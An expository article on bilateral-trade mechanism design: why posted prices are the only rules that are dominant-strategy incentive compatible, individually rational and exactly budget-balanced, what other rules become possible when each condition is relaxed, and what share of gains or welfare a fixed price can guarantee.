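The probability of trade never falls as b rises and never exceeds 1, so G never falls and rises by at most 1 in total. If we start G at zero, it is the cumulative distribution of a price, so G(t) is the probability that the price is at most t, and G(b) − G(s) is the probability that it falls between s and b. If G rises by less than 1 in total, we assign the remaining probability to a price that nobody accepts. In Čopič and Ponsatí's example, G(t) = t.

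The rule also gives each trader the same average payoff as the lottery, because x and the payoffs of the worst-off traders determine all the expected payments. When a buyer with value b faces a seller with value s, his expected payoff is the integral of G(t) − G(s) from t = s to b, which equals his average gain from accepting every posted price up to b.

### Rules with jumps

A single posted price makes the probability of trade jump from 0 to 1, so the calculation above does not cover even the simplest case of the theorem. Čopič and Ponsatí's general proof begins with jumps. They fix the buyer's report and look at how the seller's probability of trade and average price change with her value.

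Suppose the buyer reports 0.8, and a seller sells with probability 0.6 if her value is at most 0.3, with probability 0.2 if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and never if it is above 0.7. Sellers in the same range must get the same average price, or they would all report whichever value in that range earned the most. A seller whose value is 0.7 must get an average price of exactly 0.7. If she got less, she would lose by trading, and if she got more, sellers with values slightly above 0.7 would report 0.7.

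A seller at 0.3 has to be indifferent between the two steps. If she strictly preferred one of them, a seller just across the boundary would prefer it too and would lie to reach it. With p₁ as the average price on the lower step, this means

0.6·(p₁ − 0.3) = 0.2·(0.7 − 0.3),

so p₁ is about 0.433. The seller's choices are the same as if someone posted a price of 0.3 with probability 0.4 and a price of 0.7 with probability 0.2, and otherwise a price too low for any seller. A seller with a value below 0.3 accepts both prices, so she sells with probability 0.6, at an average of (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7)/0.6, which is also about 0.433. Each drop in the probability of trade becomes the probability of a price at the point where the drop occurs.

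Any probability of trade that never rises with s can be approximated by steps, and more closely with finer steps. In the limit, Čopič and Ponsatí obtain a lottery over prices that describes the seller's side of the rule for a given report by the buyer. They obtain a lottery for the buyer's side, given the seller's report, in the same way.

The last step is to show that all these lotteries are the same one. Čopič and Ponsatí deduce this from the two lotteries for a pair of reports having the same probability of trade, but the squared rule in the table shows that this alone is not enough. At any pair of reports, the seller's lottery and the buyer's lottery both give the probability (b − s)², yet each lottery changes with the other trader's report, and their average prices differ. At s = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the buyer pays 0.6 on average when he gets the item, while the seller receives 0.4. Exact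 balance rules this out, so the proof has to use the prices as well as the probabilities.

The equation for the traders' payoffs lets us extend the result to rules with jumps, because it holds for every rule that meets the three conditions. The calculation for smooth rules still works if we use generalized derivatives, which apply to functions with jumps. The result is again x(s,b) = G(b) − G(s), except possibly on a set of pairs with no area. A single posted price p is the case in which G jumps from 0 to 1 at p.

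### Several goods

The theorem concerns one indivisible item. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, study a seller and a buyer who can trade several units of several goods. Each trader privately knows how much every possible bundle is worth to them. The seller's cost rises at a constant or increasing rate as she sells more, and the buyer's value rises at a constant or decreasing rate as he buys more. Among mechanisms that don't use chance, only one kind satisfies the same three conditions. A third party chooses a basic bundle and a price for it, say a table and four chairs for $500, and the traders can trade only certain multiples of that bundle at that rate. Each trader names the number of sets they would like, and they trade the smaller number.

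Honesty is a dominant strategy in this mechanism. The trader who names the smaller number gets exactly what they want. The other trader could change the outcome only by naming an even smaller number, which would move the outcome further from what they want.

The price per set has to be constant because a rising price leaves some sellers without a dominant strategy, and a falling price does the same to some buyers. Suppose the first set costs $100 and the second $300. A seller whose cost is $150 per set gains $100 by selling two sets but loses $50 by selling only one. She should name two if the buyer wants two and none if he wants one, so she has no dominant strategy. If the price instead falls from $300 to $100, a buyer who values each set at $220 has the same problem, because he gains $40 on two sets but loses $80 on one.

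The restriction to multiples of one bundle comes from a similar conflict. Suppose Erika also owns a violin, and she and Peter can trade either the piano or the violin at preset prices, but not both. Peter prefers the piano but would be happy with the violin. If he tells the friend that either will do, he may get the violin when Erika would also have sold him the piano. If he says he wants only the piano, he gets nothing when she is willing to sell only the violin. His best message therefore depends on Erika's preferences. This conflict does not arise when one bundle always contains more of everything than the other, because the traders then disagree only about how much to trade.

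The result depends on how varied the traders' preferences may be. If two goods together are always worth the sum of their separate values, the friend can post one price for the piano and another for the violin, and let each sale depend on whether both traders accept its price. This rule meets all three conditions, even though the piano and the violin are not multiples of one bundle. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana's theorem therefore has to allow for traders who may value one good differently depending on whether they have the other, such as a buyer with room for only one instrument. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proved a similar theorem in 1995 for people who exchange many goods and whose preferences are more varied still. In their setting, too, people can trade only in proportions fixed in advance.

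### Many traders

Hagerty and Rogerson conjectured that posted prices might also be the only such mechanisms when there are more than two traders. Yoon disproved this with a counterexample that has one seller and two buyers. The price is the lower of the two buyers' reports, and the buyer with the higher report gets the item if the seller's report is below that price.

Suppose the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyers' values are 0.7 and 0.5. The buyer with 0.7 gets the item for 0.5, the other buyer's report, so he cannot lower the price, and if he reports less than 0.5 he loses the item. The seller cannot raise the price, because her report decides only whether she sells. The buyer with 0.5 could win by reporting more than 0.7, but she would then pay 0.7 for an item she values at 0.5. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for all three, and the seller receives what the winning buyer pays,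 yet the price still depends on a report.

Yoon proves that if a rule doesn't use chance, charges all buyers one price and pays all sellers one price, then under the three conditions those prices can depend only on the values of people who do not trade. With one seller and one buyer, a sale involves both, so neither's report can affect the price.

Economists call a mechanism non-bossy if nobody can change what happens to others without changing what happens to themselves. Yoon's counterexample is bossy, because the losing buyer can raise the price from 0.5 to 0.6 by changing her report and still ends up with nothing. If we add non-bossiness to the same conditions, the price has to be constant, so we are back to a posted price. A market with many traders then also needs a rule for who gets to trade, such as a queue or a lottery, because the numbers of willing sellers and willing buyers will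 usually differ at a constant price. With some further assumptions, Yoon shows that this rule cannot depend on the reported values, so a buyer who would have paid far more than the price may lose out to one who is barely willing to pay it.

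## What changes when one condition is dropped

The posted-price theorem applies to rules that make honesty a dominant strategy, never leave a trader worse off, and pass on exactly what the buyer pays, for every pair of values in an interval. Many intermediaries face weaker requirements. A government may be willing to subsidize trade, a platform can offset a loss on one sale with a profit on another, and a broker may keep some of the money. Relaxing the conditions one at a time allows rules other than posted prices, and some of them do much better.

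### A sponsor who covers every shortfall

If a sponsor will add whatever money is needed, the friend can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule. VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total value and sets payments so that each person's payoff equals the total gain, apart from an amount that their own report cannot affect. In bilateral trade, VCG is the efficient rule with threshold prices, under which the buyer pays s, the seller receives b and each gains b − s.

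Peter would pay $400 for the piano, Erika would receive $700, and the sponsor would add $300. In the uniform example, the average subsidy equals the average gains from trade, and no other payments would reduce it without driving some traders away. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) credits Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1977) with the general result that no dominant-strategy mechanism is efficient, individually rational and free of deficits.

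Unlike a posted price, the subsidy also lets the traders gain by lying together. DSIC ensures only that neither trader can gain by lying alone. If Erika reports $300 and Peter reports $800, he pays $300 and she receives $800, so each of them is $100 better off at the sponsor's expense.

A sponsor with less money can ask for a minimum gap g between the two reports. The item then sells if b − s is at least g, the buyer pays s + g and the seller receives b − g. These are threshold prices, so the rule is DSIC for every g, and neither trader ever loses. Each sale costs the sponsor b − s − 2g, which is a profit when the values are close together. In the uniform example the averages are as follows:

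| Minimum gap g | Sponsor's average cost | Expected gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (VCG) | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.064 | 0.160 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 1/2 (the profit-maximizing broker) | −0.042 | 0.083 |

### A budget that balances only on average

At a gap of 1/4, the sponsor breaks even in expectation. The buyer pays s + 1/4 and the seller receives b − 1/4, so the shortfall on a sale is b − s − 1/2, which averages zero because b − s averages 1/2 over all sales. The rule is DSIC and ex post individually rational, and it achieves the second-best gains of 9/64, compared with 1/8 at the best posted price.

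Requiring dominant strategies therefore does not by itself force a posted price. Schwartz and Wen calculate that the requirement loses about 11 percent of the second-best gains in the uniform example, but they also allow no deficit at any pair of values. If the budget has to balance only on average, requiring dominant strategies loses none of the second-best gains in this example.

This also holds for some other priors. Di Gregorio and colleagues remark that the best BIC rules found by Myerson and Satterthwaite are DSIC under some assumptions on the priors. When virtual values and virtual costs rise with the underlying values, a second-best rule that trades at a pair (b, s) also trades at any higher b or lower s. Threshold prices need only this monotonicity, which holds for every pair and not just on average. They give each trader the same expected payoff as the BIC payments did, so the expected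 budget is still zero.

The friend now bears the risk instead of the traders. Erika and Peter, whose values are 0.3 apart, would trade. He would pay $650, she would receive $450, and the friend would keep $200. For a seller with s = 0 and a buyer with b = 1, the buyer pays $250 and the seller receives $750, so the friend must pay the remaining $500. The standard deviation of the friend's result is about $94 per pair of traders. Over 1,000 independent pairs, her total would typically lie within about $3,000 of zero, while the expected gains from trade would be about $140,000. A platform could accept that risk, but a friend who helps to sell one piano might not.

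Her budget also depends on the prior, though the traders' incentives do not. Suppose she believes both values are uniform on [0,1], but sellers' values are really uniform on [0, 1/2] and buyers' on [1/2, 1]. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the gap between the values in completed sales now averages more than 1/2, and she loses about $42 per pair. Insurance could cover ordinary bad luck, and Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, point out that it in effect turns a budget condition on every outcome into a condition on the average. They add that a third party may have hidden information, and that some rules are meant to describe two people bargaining without a third party.

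What a mechanism can achieve when the budget only has to balance on average depends on who owns the item. Drexl and Kleiner mainly study an item that neither of two people owns. VCG is then a second-price auction, in which the person with the higher value gets the item and pays the other's value. With uniform values, it collects 1/3 on average. If the organizer gives each person a fixed 1/6, the budget balances on average, the item always goes to the person with the higher value, and nobody loses by taking part. When one of them already owns the item, VCG runs a deficit, and entry fees high enough to cover it would drive some traders away.

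### What the equivalence theorems preserve

The average-balance rule is an instance of a more general result that a designer can often replace a BIC rule with a DSIC one without changing anyone's expected payoff. Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved this for auctions in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*. For any Bayesian mechanism, some dominant-strategy mechanism gives each bidder the same expected probability of trade and the same expected payment at every value the bidder might have. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extended the result to a large class of collective decisions, including bilateral trade, in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*. Their DSIC rule gives every trader the same interim expected payoff as the BIC rule and produces the same expected total surplus, provided that payoffs are linear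 and each person has a single, private, independent value.

The proof has to replace rules that can make trade less likely when the buyer raises his report or the seller lowers hers, such as the BIC rule under which trade happens if exactly one report is below 1/2. Gershkov and colleagues consider all trading rules with the same average trade probabilities for each trader and pick the one with the smallest average squared probability. Suppose this rule still made trade less likely for a higher buyer's report against some seller. Since the buyer's average probability cannot fall as his report rises, the higher report must make trade more likely against some other seller. The designer could then move a little probability from the lower report to the higher one against the first seller, and the same amount back against the second. This would keep the averages the same but make the probabilities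 more even, which lowers the average square and contradicts the choice of rule. In the example, the chosen rule gives a trade probability of one half for every pair of reports.

Gershkov and colleagues note that their DSIC rule is ex post individually rational exactly when the original BIC rule was interim individually rational, so the conversion strengthens the participation guarantee without requiring anything more. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that when each person has finitely many possible types, the equivalence holds in every environment if and only if a single number captures everything that matters about how a person's type affects their comparisons between prizes. This is always true when there are only two prizes, as in bilateral trade, where a trader either has the item or doesn't.

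Neither the theorem of Gershkov and colleagues nor Whitmeyer's asks what happens to the budget at each pair of values. Myerson's example, with a seller's value of $0 or $80 and a buyer's value of $20 or $100, shows what is lost. Under the second-best rule, the first pair in the table always trades and the other two trade with probability 5/6. DSIC payments for the same trading rule look like this:

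| Seller, buyer | BIC price | Buyer pays under DSIC | Seller receives under DSIC | Left over, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $100 | $50 | $33.33 | $66.67 | −$33.33 |
| $0, $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 | $16.67 |
| $80, $100 | $80 | $100 | $80 | $16.67 |

The $0 seller gains nothing from the $20 buyer and $66.67 from the $100 buyer, for an average of $33.33, the same as under BIC. The last column adds up to zero over equally likely cases, so the budget balances on average but not in any sale. Drexl and Kleiner conclude that the equivalence fails when a budget condition must hold in every outcome. In their setting without an owner, with uniform values, a BIC rule with exact balance reaches the first-best welfare of 2/3, while the best yes-or-no DSIC rule without a deficit reaches 5/8.

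### Only a few possible values

If the friend insists on exact balance in an example like Myerson's, she has to give up some trade, but she can still do better than a posted price. Suppose that the seller's value is 0 or 0.6 and the buyer's is 0.4 or 1. Trade is worthwhile except between 0.6 and 0.4. Consider this rule:

| Seller, buyer | Probability of trade | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4 | 5/6 | 0.4 |
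| 0.6, 1 | 5/6 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | none |

The seller receives what the buyer pays in every sale, and nobody trades at a loss. To see whether the rule is DSIC, we compare the seller's payoff from honesty with her payoff from the only lie available:

| Seller's value | Buyer's report | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
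| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.167 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The seller never does worse by reporting honestly. The buyer's four cases mirror hers, so the rule is DSIC for both traders. If the four pairs of values are equally likely, the expected gains from trade are 0.417 out of a possible 0.45. The best posted price, 0.4 or 0.6, yields 0.35, and a lottery over posted prices can't do better than the best price in it.

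The rule works only if the friend breaks even when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 1. The buyer could report 0.4 and get the item with probability 5/6 at a price of 0.4, and the seller could report 0.6 and sell with probability 5/6 at 0.6. To keep both honest, the friend must charge the buyer 0.4 and pay the seller 0.6 for that 5/6 chance of trade, a shortfall of 0.2 × 5/6 = 1/6. Truthful reports raise the probability of trade from 5/6 to 1. The friend can charge the buyer his full value of 1 for the extra 1/6 and pay the seller nothing for it, which brings in 1/6 and covers the shortfall.

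The payment formulas fix what each trader pays or receives for added probability of trade when values form an interval, but they allow a range of payments when there are finitely many values. Gershkov and colleagues note this extra freedom in general terms. Here the buyer could pay anything from 0.4 to 1 per unit of added probability, and the seller could receive anything from 0 to 0.6. The rule charges the buyer 1 and pays the seller 0 because those amounts help the budget most.

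The same calculation works for any value sets of the form {0, h} for the seller and {1 − h, 1} for the buyer, with h above 1/2. The two lopsided pairs' trade probabilities can sum to at most 1/h. At h = 0.6 this maximum is 5/3, so each pair can trade with probability 5/6. Myerson's example corresponds to h = 0.8, where each can trade with probability 5/8. Expected gains in that example are $31.25, compared with $30 at the best posted price and $33.33 when the budget has to balance only on average. As h approaches 1, the maximum sum falls to 1, the same sum that a coin toss between two posted prices gives.

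*Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* (2018) also finds that posted prices are not the only DSIC and ex post individually rational rules. It calculates how much designers who are unsure of the prior lose by using only posted prices, and finds that the loss depends on the kind of uncertainty.

These rules don't extend to all values between 0 and 1 if payments must balance exactly. The friend could round the seller's report up to 0, 0.6 or 1, round the buyer's report down to 0, 0.4 or 1, and use the same table, with no trade whenever the rounded seller's value is 0.6 or 1 and the rounded buyer's value is not above it. Honesty remains a dominant strategy if she charges threshold prices. But a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 0.7 now trade with probability 5/6. The buyer's price is 0.4 and the seller's is 0, so the payments don't balance.

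If the friend returned this money as a bonus to the seller, the bonus could depend on the buyer's report but not on the seller's own. The friend would then also have to pay it when the seller keeps the item and the buyer pays nothing. The friend therefore keeps money in the in-between cases, and whether that is acceptable depends on the budget condition.

### A surplus that neither trader receives

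The no-deficit condition allows the buyer to pay more than the seller receives. If we count only the two traders, the difference is wasted, and economists call it money burning. For many rules, money burning doesn't increase the traders' total payoff. Under BIC with independent values, *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* cites a conversion that turns any rule with a surplus into one with exact balance, while keeping the same probabilities of trade and leaving the traders' total expected payoff at least as high.

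Drexl and Kleiner proved that allowing a surplus never improves a yes-or-no DSIC rule, whatever the priors. Let p be the lowest value at which a buyer trades with a seller of value 0, and let q be the highest value at which a seller trades with a buyer of value 1. When a seller of value 0 meets a buyer of value 1, the buyer pays at most p and the seller receives at least q, so q cannot exceed p without a deficit. Every seller who ever sells has a value of at most q, and every buyer who ever buys has a value of at least p. A posted price of p therefore allows every trade that the original rule allowed, and usually more, while the seller receives everything the buyer pays.

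In the uniform example, the profit-maximizing broker's rule, which has a gap of 1/2, produces gains of 1/12, and the broker keeps half. Both p and q equal 1/2 in this example. Posting that price produces gains of 1/8, all of which go to the traders, so they receive three times as much as under the broker's rule.

The argument fails for randomized rules, because a sale between a seller at 0 and a buyer at 1 can be more likely than other sales and so help pay for them. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a randomized DSIC rule with larger expected gains than any posted price. According to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, their example uses correlated values. Schwartz and Wen found no such example with independent values and suspected that correlation was essential.

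*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* shows that, even with independent priors, a DSIC rule with a surplus can give the traders an arbitrarily large multiple of their gains under the best posted price. These gains exclude the money the rule burns, and in the paper's construction each trader's own gain increases by the same factor.

#### How the construction works

Under a lottery over posted prices, the trade probabilities of pairs whose intervals don't overlap add up to at most 1. A rule with a surplus can exceed this limit, as the 5/6 rule does with two pairs. The construction chains many such pairs.

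The rule uses a grid of values between 0 and 1, which in one illustration are 0, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 and 1. It rounds the seller's report up to a threshold just above a grid point and the buyer's report down to a threshold just below one, then counts how many grid steps the buyer's rounded value lies above the seller's. If the count is zero or negative, there is no trade. With one step, trade occurs with probability about 0.51, and each further step multiplies that probability by about 1.25, giving 0.64, 0.80 and finally 1.

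Take s = 0.2 and b = 0.7. The seller's report rounds up to about 3/8 and the buyer's rounds down to about 5/8. These are two steps apart, so they trade with probability 0.64. Under the payment formulas, the buyer pays about 0.52 per sale and the seller receives about 0.48. Both gain from the sale, and the rule burns about 0.05.

In this illustration, four pairs of traders are one step apart, and the intervals between the seller's and buyer's values don't overlap from pair to pair. One such pair is a seller just above 3/8 and a buyer just below 1/2. Each pair trades with probability 0.51, so the four probabilities add up to 2.04. Under any lottery over posted prices they would add up to at most 1, because a price can fall in at most one of the intervals.

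The growth in the probabilities prevents a deficit. A seller with a value just above 3/8 could claim one just above 1/2, and a buyer with a value just below 5/8 could claim one just below 1/2. To keep both honest, the rule must charge the buyer slightly less than 1/2 and pay the seller slightly more than 1/2 for the share of trade they could get with those claims, which leaves a small shortfall. The added probability of trade covers the shortfall, because the buyer pays about 5/8 for the added part and the seller receives only about 3/8. The calculation for pairs further apart is similar, and each level depends only on the levels below it.

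The number of grid steps can grow without pushing any probability above 1 if each grid point is a large multiple of the one before, because the growth factor then stays close to 1. On a grid of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, for example, a factor of about 1.10 is enough, and even pairs only one step apart trade with probability about 0.75.

Pairs whose values lie exactly at neighbouring thresholds, one step apart, gain nothing, because the buyer pays his full value, the seller receives no more than hers, and the rule discards the whole gain. The traders' advantage comes from pairs two steps apart. By misreporting, such a pair could get part of its trade on the terms of the one-step pairs, so the rule must give it a share of the gain to keep it honest. On the grids used in the proof, that share is more than half of the possible gain.

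Finally, the example needs priors that concentrate the gains on those two-step pairs. With independent values, the priors cannot match each seller with the right buyer directly. They instead make the seller's value much more likely to be near a high grid point than a low one, and the buyer's much more likely to be near a low one. Most of the time the seller's value is higher and trade would produce no gain. A buyer's value far above the seller's is very rare because it requires an unlikely seller or an unlikely buyer. The probabilities fall fast enough that nearly all the expected gains come from pairs two steps apart, with roughly equal contributions along the grid.

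A posted price lies inside at most three of these two-step intervals, so it captures at most three contributions plus a little from the remaining pairs. The rule with a surplus captures a fixed share of every contribution. By the bounds in the proof, 160 such intervals are enough for this rule to give the traders more than ten times what any posted price does.

#### How much this helps a designer

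These priors are unusual. Drexl and Kleiner tested thousands of randomly drawn examples of their setting without an owner. In about 97 percent, no random rule did better than the best yes-or-no rule, and the largest improvement was under 1 percent of welfare. Whenever a random rule did better, it left a surplus.

In bilateral trade with independent values, the advantage of running a surplus also looks much smaller when measured by welfare, meaning the traders' total payoff including the value of an item the seller keeps. A well-chosen posted price always secures a fixed share of first-best welfare, and *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* infers from this that a surplus cannot raise welfare by a factor of more than about 1.36. With correlated values, the factor can be arbitrarily large even for welfare.

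Even if a mechanism may burn money, it cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the first-best gains. For any percentage above zero, there are independent priors under which every DSIC rule that runs no deficit achieves less, even if we count the burned money as a gain. The proof uses priors under which nearly all the possible gains come from many pairs, each with a small gain. To achieve a fixed share, a rule must let these pairs trade with substantial probability. To avoid a deficit, it must then let pairs with larger gains trade more often, and pairs with even larger gains more often still. After enough steps, the average probability of trade would have to exceed 1.

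### Traders who can be made to lose

Without ex post individual rationality, exact balance and dominant strategies allow more than posted prices. Suppose the buyer can buy at 1/2 without the seller's consent. He does best to buy whenever b is above 1/2. The seller's report has no effect, so she can't gain by lying, and she receives exactly what he pays. But a seller with s = 0.9 loses 0.4 when he buys, and she would not have agreed to the rule if she had known that he would.

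The friend cannot fix this with a fixed payment from the buyer to the seller. A seller with a value of 1 loses 1/2 in half of all cases, so she needs 1/4 to break even on average, but a buyer with a value below 1/2 never uses the option and would pay 1/4 for nothing. In the uniform example, the option also produces expected gains of 1/8, the same as a posted price of 1/2. When neither person owns the item at the start, both accept the same rule, because the person who gets the item by default has nothing to lose. Drexl and Kleiner find that, when the hazard rates of both priors never fall, the best yes-or-no rule in that setting is either an option of this kind or a posted price.

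Dropping participation does not make DSIC, exact balance and full efficiency compatible. Balancing the VCG rule would require charging the traders an extra b − s in total at each sale and nothing when there is no sale. The buyer's extra charge can depend only on s, and the seller's only on b. The two charges must sum to 0 when both values are 0 and when both are 1, so the four charges from these cases sum to 0. The same four charges apply when s = 0 and b = 1, where the pair must sum to 1, and when s = 1 and b = 0, where the pair must sum to 0. Their total must therefore also be 1, which is a contradiction. The efficient BIC rules of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet avoid it because each trader's charge only has to give the right incentive on average over the other trader's value.

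## How to set the price and how much it captures

Honesty is a dominant strategy at any posted price, so truthfulness does not require a prior. Kang and colleagues, like many others who write about posted prices, describe the price as depending only on the distribution of values. They mean that a designer who has a prior may use it to choose a price that leads to more trade, as long as she ignores the traders' reports. If her prior is wrong, some worthwhile sales fall through, but honesty is still best for both traders.

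### The best price for a known prior

With independent values, the item sells at a posted price p with probability F_S(p)·(1 − F_B(p)). The average gain per sale is the average value of the buyers who accept minus the average value of the sellers who accept. The expected gains from trade at price p are therefore

F_S(p)·(1 − F_B(p))·(E[b | b ≥ p] − E[s | s ≤ p]).

In the uniform example, buyers who accept value the good at (1 + p)/2 on average and sellers who accept value it at p/2, so the average gain from a sale is 1/2 at every price. The expected gains are p(1 − p)/2, which peak at p = 1/2 with a value of 1/8, or 75 percent of the first-best 1/6. A small error in the price reduces the gains only slightly, since a price of 0.4 or 0.6 still yields 0.12. If s is uniform on [0,1] but b is uniform on [0.5, 1.5], the best price is 0.75, and it yields 81 percent of the first-best gains.

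A designer who knows the priors gains nothing by choosing the price at random. A lottery's expected gains are the average of the expected gains at its prices, so the best of those prices does at least as well. With uniform values, a price drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 yields expected gains of 1/12, compared with 1/8 at a price of 1/2. Čopič and Ponsatí point out that a single price is also best for a designer who gives one trader's gain more weight than the other's. In the uniform example, the seller's expected gain is largest at a price of 2/3 and the buyer's at 1/3, so such a designer would choose a price between the two.

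The best posted price yields expected gains of 1/8, one ninth less than the 9/64 from the 1/4-gap rule. Čopič and Ponsatí report a loss of more than half, but only because they compare 1/8 with 9/32, which is that rule's probability of trade rather than its expected gains.

### Traders with the same prior

*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) proves that if the seller's and the buyer's values come from the same distribution, the price that maximizes expected gains from trade is the mean of that distribution. Raising the price slightly above p gains the sellers whose values are just above p and loses the buyers whose values are just above p. Because the values share a distribution, the two groups are equally likely. Each new seller adds E[max(b − p, 0)] on average, where b is the buyer's value, and each lost buyer takes away E[max(p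 − s, 0)], where s is the seller's value. The difference between these two averages is the mean minus p, so a higher price helps when p is below the mean and hurts when p is above it.

The mean price always captures at least half of the first-best gains, but for some priors it captures only slightly more than half. Suppose that each trader's value is 0 with probability 1 percent, 1 with probability 1 percent, and otherwise extremely close to 1/2, equally likely to be just above or just below. The first-best gains are about 0.0099, and nearly all of them come from trades between someone with a value of 0 or 1 and someone with a value near 1/2. At a price of 1/2, half of the traders with values near 1/2 refuse, so the expected gains are only 0.005. At a slightly lower price, all the buyers with values near 1/2 would accept, but all the sellers with such values would refuse.

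Kang and Vondrák suggest that these results partly explain why fixed prices are common in finance. Dark pools are private venues that match buyers and sellers of shares at a price copied from a public exchange, often the midpoint between its best bid and best offer. They account for about 15 percent of US equity trading, according to a 2017 paper by Duffie and Zhu that Kang and Vondrák cite. A common prior is a reasonable assumption there because the same firm may buy one day and sell the next, and the midpoint serves as an estimate of the mean. When there are many traders on each side, the best price moves from the mean towards the median, where as many traders want to sell as want to buy.

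### When half of the gains are safe

Preston McAfee showed in 2008 that when the two priors differ, any price between the two medians also secures half of the first-best gains, provided that the seller's median is no higher than the buyer's. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues generalized this result by showing that a price p secures at least a share q of the first-best gains, where q is the smaller of the seller's and the buyer's probabilities of accepting p.

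The proof is short. When a sale takes place, the gain b − s is the sum of the buyer's part, b − p, and the seller's part, p − s. The expected gains are therefore

Pr(s ≤ p)·E[max(b − p, 0)] + Pr(b ≥ p)·E[max(p − s, 0)],

which is at least q times the sum of the two averages. That sum is at least the first-best gains, because b − s is never more than max(b − p, 0) + max(p − s, 0). At a price between the medians, each trader accepts at least half the time, so q is at least 1/2.

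If the seller's median is above the buyer's, the friend can choose the price that both traders are equally likely to accept, each with probability q. Let r be the probability that b is at least s. Whenever b is at least s, at least one of the two traders accepts, so r is at most 2q and the price captures at least a share r/2 of the gains. The actual share is often higher. In the uniform example, r is 1/2, so the guarantee is 25 percent, but the price captures 75 percent. The guarantee also weakens as worthwhile trades become rarer. According to Lin and colleagues, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also prove a better guarantee, which shrinks only with the logarithm of 1/r.

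### Why no share of the gains is safe for every prior

Without such conditions, no positive share of the gains from trade can be guaranteed. Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski prove this in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* with an example in which values lie between 0 and a large number t. The buyer's density is proportional to e⁻ᵇ, so his value is usually low, and the seller's is proportional to eˢ, so hers is usually close to t.

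The product of the two densities is proportional to e⁻⁽ᵇ⁻ˢ⁾, so the likelihood of a pair of values depends only on the gap between them. The pairs that would gain from trade are therefore spread almost evenly along the scale from 0 to t, with a typical gap of about 1. A posted price produces a sale only if it falls between the two values, so only pairs near the price trade. In suitable units, the first-best gains are about t − 2, while no price yields more than about 2. The best price captures 24 percent of the first-best gains when t = 10, 11 percent when t = 20, and 2 percent when t = 100.

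The posted-price theorem implies that no other rule meeting its three conditions does better here. By contrast, Liu and colleagues proved that the second-best mechanism under BIC always achieves at least half of the first-best gains.

Blumrosen and Dobzinski add that the share of the gains may not be very informative when there is so little to gain. With t = 10, the seller's value averages about 9, the first-best gains are about 0.0004, and the best price loses roughly 0.003 percent of welfare. This argument is more persuasive to someone who cares about who ends up with the item than to a platform that exists to bring about trades.

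### How much welfare a price can guarantee

Setting the price at the seller's median value, M, always secures at least half of the optimal welfare. Suppose the buyer's value is b. If b is at least M, the seller accepts half the time, and the item goes to the buyer for a welfare of b. Welfare is lost only if the seller's value is between M and b, which happens at most half the time, and the loss is at most b. If b is below M, nobody trades. Welfare is lost only if the seller's value is below b, which happens at most half the time, and the loss is less than M. The other half of the time, the seller keeps an item worth at least M to her. In both cases, the expected loss is no greater than the expected welfare achieved.

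Setting the price at the buyer's median value can lose almost all of the welfare. Suppose the seller's value is always 1, while the buyer's is close to 0 with probability 51 percent and 1,000 with probability 49 percent. The median price is close to 0, so the seller refuses to trade and welfare is 1 instead of about 490. Blumrosen and Dobzinski instead set the price so that buyer values above it contribute half of the buyer's average value, which always secures at least half of the optimal welfare.

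A single price chosen from only one trader's prior cannot guarantee more than half of the optimal welfare. For example, the designer might know only that the seller's value is equally likely to be about 0 or about 1. If the price is below 1 and the buyer's value is a million, the seller refuses half the time, which loses about half the welfare. If the price is 1 or more and the buyer's value is 0.99, the buyer always refuses, and half the time the item stays with a seller who barely values it, which again loses about half.

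A lottery can protect the designer against both possibilities. Blumrosen and Dobzinski draw a number x between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, with density 1/x, and post the price that the seller accepts with probability x. Let b be the buyer's value and y the probability that the seller's value is below b. In the worst case, the seller's value never exceeds b, so first-best welfare is b. For each x between 1/e and y, the buyer accepts the price and the seller accepts it with probability x. The density 1/x cancels that probability, so these sales contribute (y − 1/e)·b. The case where the seller's value equals b contributes (1 − y)·b whether or not she sells. The total is (1 − 1/e)·b, about 63 percent of first-best welfare, for every b. A designer who knows both priors can pick the best price in the lottery, so a single price also guarantees 63 percent.

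Kang and colleagues improved on 1 − 1/e by 0.0001, showing that it was not the limit. Cai and Wu (2023), in *On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, then proved a much larger guarantee of 0.72. They wrote the search for the worst pair of priors as an optimization problem and approximated it with finite programs that a computer can solve. They also found priors under which no price secures more than 0.7381. To achieve 0.72, the designer only needs to choose the best of 16 prices, each a fixed multiple of first-best welfare. Independently, Liu, Ren and Wang (2023), in *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades*, proved a guarantee of 0.71 and the same upper limit. Giambartolomei and de Keijzer, in *On the Approximation Ratio of Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanisms*, later showed that the best possible guarantee lies between 0.7292 and 0.73805.

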